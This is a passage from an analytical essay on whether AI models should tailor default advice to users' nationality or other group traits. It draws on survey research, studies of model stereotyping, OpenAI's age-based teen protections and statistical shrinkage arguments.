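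As an invented example, suppose 65 percent of people in a woman's country want advice that starts from their parents' agreement, and the general default suits the other 35 percent. Changing the default would give 30 more people in every hundred a suitable first answer without asking them to do anything. She might be one of the people the change makes worse off, but keeping the general default would disappoint almost twice as many. Objections to group defaults often compare them with knowing the individual, which isn't possible when she has said nothing about herself.

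A general default also raises a question of fairness, because people it suits can ignore the settings page, while everyone else has to explain themselves or put up with poor answers. Sunstein (2012) defends personalised defaults in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* and quotes the economist Esther Duflo on a similar inequality. She argues that richer people have many decisions made for them and are on the right track if they do nothing, while most poor people who do nothing are on the wrong track.

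Some evidence suggests that group information improves a default's fit to individuals on average. *Alignment by Stereotyping* compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of 1,000 real respondents. When the models received a respondent's group profile, the average correlation with that person's own answers rose for five of seven models. It rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-5.1. The gain was largest for models whose answers without a profile had fitted people worst. However, the profiles also pulled the models' answers for many respondents towards those typical of their group. The profiles listed attributes such as age, education, occupation and continent, so the study doesn't show how much a default based on country alone would help.

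### Sunstein's argument and the replies to it

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, compares three ways of dealing with people who differ. An institution can set one default for everyone, require each person to choose, or set different defaults for different people. He recommends weighing the burden of making decisions against the harm from errors.

An assistant might compare the burden on a user of answering a question about her preferences (c) with the harm of a badly fitting reply (e), weighted by the share of users whom the default fits badly (p). If answering ensures a good reply, asking everyone is worthwhile when c < p × e. In the invented country above, the general default fits 65 percent of people badly, so a question is worth asking if its burden is less than 0.65e. With the group default, the limit falls to 0.35e, so a more accurate default leaves fewer questions worth asking.

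Sunstein concludes that personalised defaults have almost all the advantages of choosing for oneself, without the effort. Friends and spouses do something similar when they order for each other in a restaurant. In *Deciding by Default*, the published version of the argument, he adds that people would be overwhelmed if they had to choose everything, so defaults promote autonomy by leaving them time for other choices.

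His best cases, however, use a person's own past choices. He treats defaults based on demographics as a less ambitious version, and his main example is retirement plans. He cites evidence that defaults that account for differences between employees, especially in age, can make people 60 percent more likely to enrol in the default plan. An employee's age bears directly on which plan suits her because it largely determines how long her money will stay invested, but her nationality has no such connection with how much weight she should give her parents' wishes.

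Sunstein also requires that the defaults be accurate, that the people who set them be trustworthy, and that users be able to opt out. He warns of companies that give customers something free and enrol them in a monthly charge unless they object. A localised assistant raises a similar worry if a government is paying for it. Opting out is also hard for a user who can't see the default.

He concedes that accurate defaults can raise privacy problems and don't teach people anything. Someone who has to choose may learn about the options and about herself. If the assistant asked the woman how much her parents' agreement matters to her, she might realise that she had been avoiding the question.

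Sunstein also accepts that people who benefit from variety may be better off choosing for themselves, because a default based on their past choices will give them more of the same. New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice* argues that he is far too cautious here and suggests that a sophisticated default could include a set amount of diversity. That might work for breakfast cereal, one of the review's examples. It would help less with advice about a family, because an assistant that occasionally departed from the national pattern would do so regardless of which users needed different advice. The assistant would do better to give every user in the country the usual advice and at least one serious alternative.

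### A survey that looked for agreement

In 2025, OpenAI also consulted people around the world, but looked for what they had in common. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how it used the views of about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries to revise the Model Spec, and so the general default. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of a series of prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

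Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI proposed changes based on views that participants shared, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views, because the model that applied it had already learned from data related to human preferences. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English, so some of the people whom the general default suits worst could not take part.

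*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same survey, presents two sets of criteria for good replies. The full set averages 15.4 criteria per prompt, some of them contradictory. The core set usually keeps four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. Selecting for agreement in this way can disadvantage minority views, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core set often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives.

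One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full criteria included explaining the Islamic context and avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core set included neither, but it did include mentioning gender equality.

On new replies, the core criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking in 76 percent of comparisons, about as often as the full set did. But both sets predicted individual participants' choices only a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

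OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several, each based on a different set of values. These need not correspond to countries. A default that a user chose from a menu would be a stated preference, while one that the software assigned by location would be a group default.

### When a group rule binds: age

Users can override most defaults by asking for something else, but teenagers can't remove the protections for their age group by saying they are mature. The 2025 version of the Model Spec allows system-level rules to vary with user characteristics, and OpenAI gives age as its example. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for users aged 13 to 17, which put their safety first even when it conflicts with other goals.

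ChatGPT predicts users' ages to decide whom the rules apply to. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she is active and how long the account has existed. The system can classify a user as a minor even if she gave an adult's date of birth when she signed up. In December 2025, OpenAI said it would also use the under-18 version when it had incomplete information or wasn't confident about someone's age.

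If the system predicts that an account belongs to a minor, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens. This version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards. It may also limit some features, and it shows no advertisements. The account stays active. If an updated prediction caused the move, the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

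An adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a minor can correct this through Persona, an outside verification company. She submits a live selfie, an identity document or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes these within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI. Once she proves she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting her age. She can also check her account's age category in the settings, whereas users usually can't check a default based on their country.

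### Why age and not nationality

A rule that binds people who don't want it needs a stronger justification than an ordinary default. One argument for the age rule is that the two possible mistakes differ in seriousness. Let H be the harm of treating a minor as an adult, C the cost of treating an adult as a minor, and p the probability that the user is a minor. Protection is worthwhile when p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means:

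p > C / (C + H)

If H is nine times C, the system should apply the teen version whenever the probability exceeds 10 percent. Many of the people it restricts would then be adults, who would have to show their face or an identity document to a company they may never have heard of. This burden is real but limited, since they need to verify only once.

When a default is based on nationality, it's hard to say which mistake is worse. Advice could lead the woman to give up a career if it gives her parents too much weight, or damage her family if it gives them too little. Since neither mistake is clearly more harmful, an assistant has no reason to override what she says she wants with a guess.

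Age is also more closely connected to the reason for the rule. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles, recommends a more protective approach for younger users, and OpenAI says its approach is grounded in developmental science. Some 17-year-olds have better judgment than some adults, so the rule is unfair to them, but it stops applying when they turn 18. A binding rule based on nationality could apply to an adult for life, on the assumption that people from her country are less able to decide for themselves.

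The evidence that corrects a mistake also differs. A birth certificate settles whether someone is a minor. A passport can prove which country the woman is from, but no document can show whether she shares its customs, so her own word is the best evidence available.

A person's location can still expose her to danger. If she wants to publish a joke about religion in a country where blasphemy is a crime, the assistant should warn her about the law before she posts it, but no binding rule is needed.

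## What group profiles do to people who differ from their group

An assistant that knows a user's country can usually predict her values a little better than one that knows nothing about her. How much better depends on how far people in the same country agree. Researchers measure this by dividing the variation in survey answers into two parts. Between-group variation is how much the countries' averages differ from one another, and within-group variation is how much the people of one country differ among themselves. The share that lies between countries is:

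between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance)

If differences between countries accounted for 100 percent of the variation in answers, everyone in a country would give the same answer, and nationality would be enough to predict it. At zero percent, every country would have the same average, so knowing a person's nationality would not help predict their answer.

### How far compatriots agree

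Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked for national differences in three collections of surveys. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two used representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter. People nearly everywhere agreed that values of autonomy, relatedness and competence were important. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values that members of a culture share. The woman's question about her parents is arguably about conformity, so her country may be more informative here than on most other subjects.

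Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies and found that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. All the studies used the framework of Geert Hofstede, whose 1980 book popularized scoring countries on dimensions such as individualism. In Hofstede's data, country accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variation in people's answers. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of such scores, cites a review in which country explained 1.2 percent of the variation in individualism.

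The share also depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) calculated it for 243 questions from the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries.

| Subject | Average share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

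Even on the topics at the top of the table, people differed more within countries than between them. The importance people gave to family varied very little from country to country. The woman therefore probably cares about her family wherever she comes from, but that isn't enough to decide whether she should turn down the job.

Knowing a stranger's country makes a guess about that person's score only a little more accurate, even when country explains 20 percent of the variance. Guessing the country's average instead of the world average shrinks the typical error by about 11 percent, to √0.8 of its former size. With Hofstede's 4.2 percent, the reduction is about 2 percent, and even for sexuality it is only about 17 percent.

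Other groups are not obviously more informative. Science Trends' *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level*, a summary of research by Paul Hanel, compares the political attitudes of the richest and poorest tenths of a society. The two groups' attitudes overlap by 87 percent. If one person is picked at random from each tenth, the poorer one has a 59 percent chance of being further to the left, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

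National averages can be useful for comparing countries, and Hofstede defended his scores on that ground. But assuming that the average describes each person in a country is a mistake, which researchers call the ecological fallacy. Putting a country's cultural scores in the system message, as Agarwal and colleagues did in one of their tests, can very easily lead a model to make this mistake.

### Seven models and 1,000 survey respondents

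*Alignment by Stereotyping*, published in September 2026, tested what models do with a group profile. The researchers drew 1,000 people at random from a dataset based on the World Values Survey and chose 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models then answered the questions in three conditions:

- **No information.** The model answered from its "general perspective", which produced one set of answers for everyone.
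- **Profile.** The model received the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.
- **Dialogue.** The model read a conversation about careers or investments and then had to answer as the user would.

The model was also instructed to tailor its answer to the user's situation in the profile condition, but to adopt the user's perspective in the dialogue condition. Some of the difference between conditions may come from the wording of the instructions.

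The study measures accuracy as the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the respondent's own, averaged over all respondents. It would be 1 if the two sets of answers rose and fell together perfectly. Some questions use a scale of 1 to 4 and others a scale of 1 to 10, and the published formula doesn't adjust for this. A model could raise its score somewhat just by giving higher numbers on longer scales, so changes in accuracy are more informative than its level.

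To calculate the homogenisation rate, the researchers found the median answer to each question within a group, such as people with the same level of education. They then measured how far each respondent's own answers were from these medians, and how far the model's answers for that respondent were. A respondent counted as homogenised if the model's answers were closer to the medians than the respondent's own. The rate is the share of respondents who were homogenised, averaged over the six attributes.

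The rate was about 50 percent when the answers came from another person in the same group instead of the model. This human baseline is unsurprising, because when two people are picked at random from the same group, each is equally likely to be the more typical one.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue (career / investment) | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
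|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
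| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

GPT-5.1 became slightly more accurate, but in 80.8 percent of cases its answers were more typical of the group than the respondent's own answers were. Qwen2.5 7B homogenised 69.4 percent of respondents in this way even though it became less accurate, so homogenisation doesn't depend on a gain in accuracy. In both model families with two sizes, the larger model homogenised more people. This is worrying, but two families are too few to establish a trend.

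To check whether the groups themselves mattered, the researchers also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For five models, the real rate was significantly higher than the shuffled ones on all six attributes, so those models were pulling people towards their own group and not merely towards the middle of the scale. The test doesn't show how much of GPT-5.1's 80.8 percent comes from each pull.

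### A good forecast can look like a stereotype

Suppose a forecaster knows only which group the woman belongs to and has to guess her answer to each question. The guess with the smallest average error is the group's median answer, which is also the study's definition of the typical answer. A forecaster who always guessed the median would homogenise everyone who differed from the group at all. The best guess from group membership alone would therefore score 100 percent on the study's measure of homogenisation, where a high score is supposed to be bad.

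The measure also doesn't compare the model's answers with the person's own. In the invented example below, the woman and two models each answer three questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The last two columns give the straight-line distance between sets of answers.

| | Weight of parents' wishes | Importance of religion | Importance of income | Distance from group | Distance from her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
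| Group's typical answers | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Her own answers | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Model A | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Model B | 10 | 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

Model A's answers are much closer to hers than the group's answers are. She still counts as homogenised, because Model A's answers are also closer to the group's than her own are. Model B gets all her answers wrong, yet she counts as having kept her individuality. The rate measures how much individuality the answers have lost, not how badly they predict her.

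Another of the study's measures is more helpful for telling a stereotype from a forecast. It compares the differences between groups in the models' answers with those between groups of real people. A sound forecaster has little reason to exaggerate group differences, but five of the seven models did, including Qwen2.5 72B by about 46 percent. GPT-5.1 slightly understated them. "Stereotyping" therefore seems a fair word for most of the models, while GPT-5.1's results could also come from a cautious forecaster who knew six facts about each person.

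The study doesn't report how accurate the predictions would have been if the researchers had simply used the group's typical answers for everyone. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-5.1 improved on the group average. If it did, it made better use of the profile than the study's title suggests.

Within groups, GPT-5.1's answers varied only about 55 percent as much as real people's did. This lost variation matters even when the forecast is good. When a pollster predicts the median answer for everyone, respondents never notice the many errors. But an assistant that bases its advice on the same prediction passes those errors on to users, and people far from the median get the worst advice.

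### Conversations with invented users

All seven models had a lower homogenisation rate when they read a dialogue instead of a profile. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 80.8 to 32.4 percent. The researchers suggest that assistants with memory should build up a history of the individual instead of storing demographic labels. The experiment gives little support for this advice, though it may well be good.

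GPT-5.1 was less accurate after the dialogues (0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments) than with no information at all (0.584). Four of the seven models show this pattern on both subjects, with answers that became less like the group's but no closer to the person's own.

This is less surprising given how the researchers made the dialogues. GPT-5 played each user based on the same demographic profile, and a smaller model replied. In one example, a 57-year-old Serbian clerk asks which short course would raise his pay fastest: advanced Excel, basic bookkeeping or project administration. The age, job and country belong to a real survey respondent, but GPT-5 made up the interest in Excel, so it isn't evidence about what that respondent wants.

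The clerk's case also shows that an unusual answer does not necessarily reflect the individual's own views. Llama 3.1 8B rated the clerk's confidence in elections from 1 (a great deal) to 4 (none at all). It chose 3 with the profile and 1 after both dialogues. But after the dialogue about investments, its explanation for choosing 1 was that he had no confidence at all, which is a 4 on this scale.

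Qwen2.5 72B stayed closest to the group after the dialogues, with a homogenisation rate of 71.7 percent. It was also the most accurate of the seven models on both subjects. Relying on the group was sensible because the conversations gave no reliable information about the individual beyond the profile.

The length of the conversation affected homogenisation in some models. In the career dialogues, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate was 85.1 percent after one exchange, 80.5 percent after three and 23.6 percent after five. The researchers think enough personal detail had accumulated by the fifth exchange to override the group's typical answers. That would help a user with unusual values if the details were her own.

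To see whether the effect held for real people, the researchers used 80 conversations from PRISM. For three of the four models, answers based on the conversations were significantly further from the groups' typical answers than answers based on profiles were. The users could have expressed their own views in these conversations, but the check measured only distance from the group, so it can't show whether the answers came closer to the person.

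A small trial with GPT-5.1 came closest to testing stated views. Along with the profile, the model received statements taken from the respondent's own survey answers, such as "this user strongly values family". The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. The researchers suspect that the statements acted as further clues to group membership. If so, a user who explains her values could end up looking more typical of her group. However, the model may also have become more accurate, since it had information from the respondent's own answers. The study does not report accuracy for this trial.

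### Predicting one person from demographics

Language models fail to predict individual values from demographics, according to *Alignment by Stereotyping*'s summary of *Can language models reason about individualistic human values and preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2025).

The newer study's gains suggest a slightly milder conclusion. GPT-5.1 gained only 0.029, but repeated runs differed by much less than that, so the improvement is probably real. A developer with millions of users might reasonably want it, but the woman probably wouldn't notice it.

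As profiles become more detailed, there are soon few or no people who match them, as happens with narrow groups in national surveys. If each of the six attributes had five categories, there would be 15,625 possible profiles, but the study had only 1,000 respondents. The researchers therefore calculated typical answers for one attribute at a time. A model given all six has to infer what a middle-aged, well-educated immigrant in Asia is likely to think, often with few or no such respondents to check the inference against. How the group is signalled also matters, since Tonneau and colleagues found that the type of cue affected answers more than the group itself did.

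Country may be the wrong group to use. Taras and colleagues conclude that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies than of countries. If so, and if the woman is a nurse, a default for nurses might suit her better than a national one.

*Endogenous Partitions* derives groups from people's own answers to the World Values Survey. It divides people to minimise antagonism within each group, defined by how far a person's answers lie from those of the other members. Using two or three such groups reduced antagonism substantially, by about ten times as much as dividing people by identity traits such as gender. The comparison somewhat favours the survey-based groups, because they were chosen to minimise antagonism, but it still suggests that someone who wants to group people by their values should ask about their values. An assistant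 that had asked would have some information about the individual user and would have less need of the group.

### Essentialism and dissenters

An assistant essentialises if it assumes that a person's group determines what they value. It would then assume that the woman's nationality means she believes in deferring to parents. If she said otherwise, it would see her as confused or untypical, or think she didn't really mean it.

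The survey evidence counts heavily against this view of people, and so does the history of many borders. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which British administrators created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for their own convenience. Even where a culture is real and old, its members share in it unequally, as Vader (2025) describes in *Cultural Normativity Index*.

Mistaken group defaults mostly harm dissenters, people who belong to a community but reject some of what most of its members believe. Dissenters have to disclose the most to get suitable advice, and they also have the most to lose by disclosing it. Suppose a man has quietly stopped believing in his family's religion and asks an assistant how to get through a religious holiday at home. A default based on his community might suggest prayers to prepare and relatives to visit. To get advice that fits, he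 has to tell the assistant that he has lost his faith, which may not be safe to have on record. A believer would get suitable advice without disclosing anything.

People who disagree with their group may also have turned to the assistant because they can't talk to anyone nearby. If the assistant repeats the opinion of a woman's relatives, she may take it for an independent judgment, when it is a summary of what people like her relatives tell survey interviewers.

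Group defaults could also slow change in a community's customs. Customs change partly because people who doubt them find out that others do too. The respondents in *Alignment by Stereotyping* were surveyed between 2017 and 2022, and a default based on such data would keep presenting the majority opinion of those years as what people there think now. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, and a single assistant would have to be very popular for it to matter much.

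A person's country best predicts their views on sexuality and religion, which are also among the subjects where dissent can be most dangerous. A developer who looked only at predictive value would start with those subjects. But about 70 percent of the variation in them lies within countries, and a wrong guess about someone's sexuality or faith can do far more harm than a wrong guess about their views on technology.

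Defenders of group defaults can answer that a default need not essentialise. Rich's stereotypes were provisional, and an assistant can likewise treat nationality as weak evidence. An assistant that does so will leave the woman's parents out of it once she asks. If it keeps returning to them, it is treating her origin as more authoritative than her own account of herself.

This answer is convincing but limited, because it helps only those who speak up. The cousin still gets the wrong advice at first, and he has good reasons not to correct it. *Alignment by Stereotyping* doesn't settle how readily models give up a provisional assumption, because its simulated users never contradicted one with a real person's views.

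### Whom the general default suits

A stronger reply is that ignoring groups doesn't solve the problem. In the condition with no information, each model gave the same set of answers for all 1,000 people. Yet the study reports a homogenisation rate of about 50 percent for this condition, the same as the human baseline, because the rate measures only whether answers are close to those of the person's own group. An assistant that treats everyone alike can therefore seem to respect individual differences.

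The answers in that condition were similar across models, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.93, and they were not neutral. The researchers call this pattern a shared cultural baseline. The study doesn't report which respondents the baseline fitted best, though Jeripity Venkata's results suggest it was individualists.

Whether someone is a dissenter therefore depends partly on the default. Suppose the woman wants to follow her parents' wishes, as most people in her country would. Her preference is conventional at home, but she has to explain it to an assistant that assumes she should put her own career first. The cousin gets suitable advice from the same assistant without saying anything. A developer who keeps the general default to protect the cousin is, in doing so, leaving the woman to explain herself.

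The reply shows that leaving out group information also harms some people, but not that including it would harm fewer. Profiles made two of the seven models less accurate and helped most where the general default was worst. A developer with a poor general default could improve it for everyone before deciding to sort users by origin.

The two errors also differ in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. When the general default gives the woman unsuitable advice, it gives her the same advice as anyone else with her question, whereas a group default gives her unsuitable advice because of where she comes from. Many people would mind the group-based error more, even if the advice was equally unsuitable, and an immigrant who has spent years correcting other people's assumptions might mind it a great deal.

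A general default that sets out several options, as *CCD-Bench* recommends, would serve both the woman and her cousin adequately. But it would still have to put something first, and a reply that opens with her salary and doesn't mention her parents until the fourth paragraph suggests that they should count for less.

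## Combining group information with what a person says

An assistant that knows the woman's country can start from the average there and adjust its estimate as it learns more about her. Rich wanted stereotypes to work this way in 1979, but a program also needs a rule for how far to adjust after each new piece of information. The standard statistical rule is called shrinkage because it shrinks an uncertain estimate towards the average.

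### How far to move

Let τ² be the variance of people's preferences around their group's mean. The assistant sees only signals of a person's preference, such as a question about rents abroad. Each signal is the preference plus a random error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the mean of n signals has an error variance of σ²/n.

The assistant then mixes the signals with the group mean:

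estimate = w × (mean of the person's signals) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

A high w exposes the estimate to noise in the signals, while a low w treats the person as more typical than she may be. Averaged over everyone in the group, the expected squared error is:

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which means that w × σ²/n = (1 − w) × τ². Solving for w gives:

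w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The group mean counts for less when the members of the group differ more and when the assistant has more signals. If everyone in the group had the same preference, τ² would be zero and the assistant could ignore the signals.

### The job offer in numbers

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much weight the advice should give to parents' wishes. The mean is 7 in the woman's country and 6 worldwide, and her own preference is 3. Let τ² and σ² both be 4, so a typical compatriot is about two points from the country's mean and a typical cue is about two points from her actual preference. All these numbers are invented.

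The assistant rates her question about rents as a 3. With only this cue, w is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, and the estimate is 5. With four cues that average 3, w rises to 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the estimate falls to 3.8.

| What the assistant uses | Estimate for her | Squared error for her | Expected squared error, average compatriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| World mean | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Group mean | 7 | 16 | 4 |
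| Group mean and one cue | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Group mean and four cues | 3.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The group default cuts members' average squared error from 5 to 4 but raises hers from 9 to 16. A developer who tracked only the average would report a 20% reduction in error.

Cues help her a great deal, but the group mean still pulls her estimate towards it. Allowing for noise in the cue, the expected squared error for someone in her position is 5 if one cue is combined with the group mean and 4 if the cue is used alone. In general, including the group mean makes the estimate worse for anyone whose squared distance from it exceeds 2τ² + σ²/n. With one cue, this threshold is 12, equivalent to a distance of about 3.5 points, so the rule helps a compatriot at 4 but hurts the woman at 3. The rule minimises error over the whole group, but doesn't guarantee a better estimate for any one member.

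### Getting the inputs wrong

The rule depends on an accurate value of τ². A developer who believed that people in her country mostly agree might set it to 1. One cue would then lower the estimate only to 6.2, and four cues would lower it to 5. Stereotyping works much like this. The developer may have the group's mean right and still be far too slow to believe anyone who differs from it. Surveys find that most variation in values lies within countries, so a small τ² would need good evidence.

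The cues may also be less independent than they look. If she asked four questions about visas on the same evening, they probably share whatever error the first one had. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the estimate from the four cues should be about 4.5 instead of 3.8.

A cue is worse still when the assistant uses her group to interpret it. If the assistant takes a phrase as a sign of deference to parents because people from her country use it, that interpretation already reflects her country, so combining it with the group mean counts her country twice.

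### A statement as evidence and as an instruction

Suppose the product has a slider for how much family wishes should count, and she sets it to 3. The rule can treat that setting as an unusually clear signal, with a noise variance of 0.25, so w is 4 / 4.25, or 0.94, and the estimate is 3.24. If the assistant treats the setting as an instruction, it uses 3.

Nobody would notice a difference of 0.24 in a reply, but all of it comes from her nationality. If a woman from a country with a mean of 2 and the same variance set the slider to the same place, she would get 2.94. The assistant would treat the two women differently because of where they come from, even though both told it how they want to be treated.

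The rule does this because it treats the signal as an imperfect measure of a true preference. That makes sense for a search for rents, but it fits an instruction badly. When she gives an instruction, she is deciding how the assistant should behave, so the assistant has no hidden quantity left to estimate.

As someone who favours the evidence view could point out, people misjudge what they will want, so their statements are noisy too. But when a statement is clear, the group mean does little to correct the error. Taking her setting at face value gives an average squared error of 0.25 across people from her country, and mixing in the group mean lowers it to about 0.235. The group mean therefore reduces the error by only about 0.015 once she has stated a preference, whereas the group default reduced it by a full point when the assistant knew nothing about what she wanted.

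Vague statements are harder. If she writes "of course my parents matter to me", her statement might be as noisy as an ordinary cue, and half of the estimate would then come from her country. Background sometimes helps people understand each other, so relying on her country this much isn't plainly wrong, but the assistant has alternatives. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October revision asks the model to address every likely meaning of an ambiguous request, if it can. The assistant could write one paragraph on how to win her parents over and another on how to go without their agreement.

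### When the assistant may check

A person's clear statement should settle the question it was about. The assistant has reason to check with her if the statement may not apply to the present question, for instance because she made it long ago or for another purpose, or if acting on it would be hard to undo.

As Mowshowitz describes the October revision, the model should also check with the person when it expects that she might not endorse her own request on reflection, or when there is a new opportunity she might want. The second case is easier. If she has asked for help refusing the job and the assistant finds that the employer lets new staff start six months late, it should tell her before drafting the refusal, though she may still refuse.

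The expectation about reflection is riskier because the assistant could base it on her group. In a country with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, a setting of 3 would be surprising. An assistant that checked surprising settings would make dissenters confirm their views, but not other users.

There is a statistical case for asking her to confirm, since an unusual setting is more likely to be a slip. She might have misread the ends of the slider. But the product can catch slips by describing every user's setting in words, such as "your parents' wishes will count for little". A fair test for any other check is whether the assistant would ask the same question of someone from another country who had written the same thing. If she confirms, the assistant should stop asking, because repeated questions would pressure her to change her answer.

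### When a question is worth asking

Before the assistant has any cue, its expected squared error is 4. A clear answer cuts that to about 0.24, so asking saves about 3.76. If V is the expected squared error now and s is the noise in her answer, the saving is:

V² / (V + s)

Asking is worthwhile if the burden of the interruption is smaller than this saving. The saving falls to 1.78 after one cue and to 0.61 after four. If the burden were equivalent to 1, the assistant should ask at the start or after one cue, but not after four.

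In this example, knowing her country reduces the squared error by 1 point, and asking her a question reduces it by a further 3.76. One good question might therefore improve an assistant's first answers more than a national profile would, if users put up with being asked.

The developer has to decide how much an error matters, because squared error on a ten-point scale doesn't measure how much it annoys the user. A wrong guess about emojis does almost no harm, and few users would want to be asked about them. With the job offer, an error could do much more harm, and a question may be worthwhile even after four cues.

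By the same reasoning, a question is pointless when the assistant is already almost sure of the answer. Clubic reports an example from the Model Spec in which a user who has talked about a group of three restaurants asks for a three-to-five-year marketing plan. The model should fill in the restaurants' names without asking which company he means, because asking would only make him repeat himself.

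All this depends on the assistant asking a useful question. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29 percent of frontier models' attempts to find out a user's preferences made the reply fit those preferences worse than a generic one. A model that asks about the wrong thing takes up the user's time and may then tailor its reply to an irrelevant answer.

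### Choosing the questions

Bose and colleagues' system, CAPE, chooses its questions using a version of the same mathematics. Before a conversation with a new user, it learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. After each answer, it updates its estimate of every preference, including those it never asks about. It chooses the next question based on how uncertain its estimate of each preference is, or on how much the answer would reveal about the others.

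In one example, two simulated users want to know why someone might walk to work. One likes a conversational tone, so CAPE next asks about humour. The other rejects that tone, and CAPE asks about formal definitions.

The researchers tested it with simulated users, who cared about two to four aspects of a reply on average, and let it ask five questions. In the table, a generic reply scores 0 and a reply written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

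| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask informative questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| The same model, trained by trial and error to ask | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE did best in every test, with a model of about 12,000 parameters compared with 8 billion for a competing model. But it beat the average by only four to six points, and using the average requires no questions. Five questions may be too many for that gain if someone only wants to know how to treat back pain. The simulated users didn't mind the interruptions or change their minds, so real people would probably be harder for the system to handle.

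The average in this test covered all the simulated users, so it was a general default, and it worked well. The result does not show how well national averages would work. It suggests that a developer can do much to meet users' preferences by finding out what users as a whole want for each kind of task.

CAPE's correlations also carry a mild version of the risk in group defaults. Its first guess will be wrong for someone who dislikes a chatty tone but loves jokes, because most people who dislike that tone don't love jokes. But she can correct the guess by answering one question about humour, and CAPE doesn't need her age or nationality to ask it.

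### Learning from choices

An assistant can also start from a guess and learn from what the user picks. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, studied how to form the first guess when a new product has no earlier users. They have a language model describe a person's likely trade-offs in familiar units. For a Swiss commuter, the model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel and how much extra to go by train. Software converts these figures into a first guess, then updates it as she makes real choices.

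They tested the method on seven sets of choices, on subjects such as travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before the user had made any choices, the method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a starting estimate with no information. When the language model instead predicted the next choice directly from the user's past choices, it was never significantly more accurate than the method, and was up to 18 points less accurate. This is a reason to keep the arithmetic outside the language model.

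On most of the datasets, a starting estimate based only on the task was almost as useful as one that also used facts about the person. This is weaker evidence against group profiles than it seems, because the version without personal facts could still describe the user as "a Swiss intercity traveller", which includes her country. Further details, such as age and income, added little.

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model how uncertain it was. Its ranges were far too narrow and would have needed widening about 16-fold, so the researchers set the uncertainty themselves. With an error that large, the assistant would take the standard deviation in the woman's country to be 2/16 of a point instead of 2 points, and even her clear statement of 3 would move its estimate only from 7 to about 6.8.

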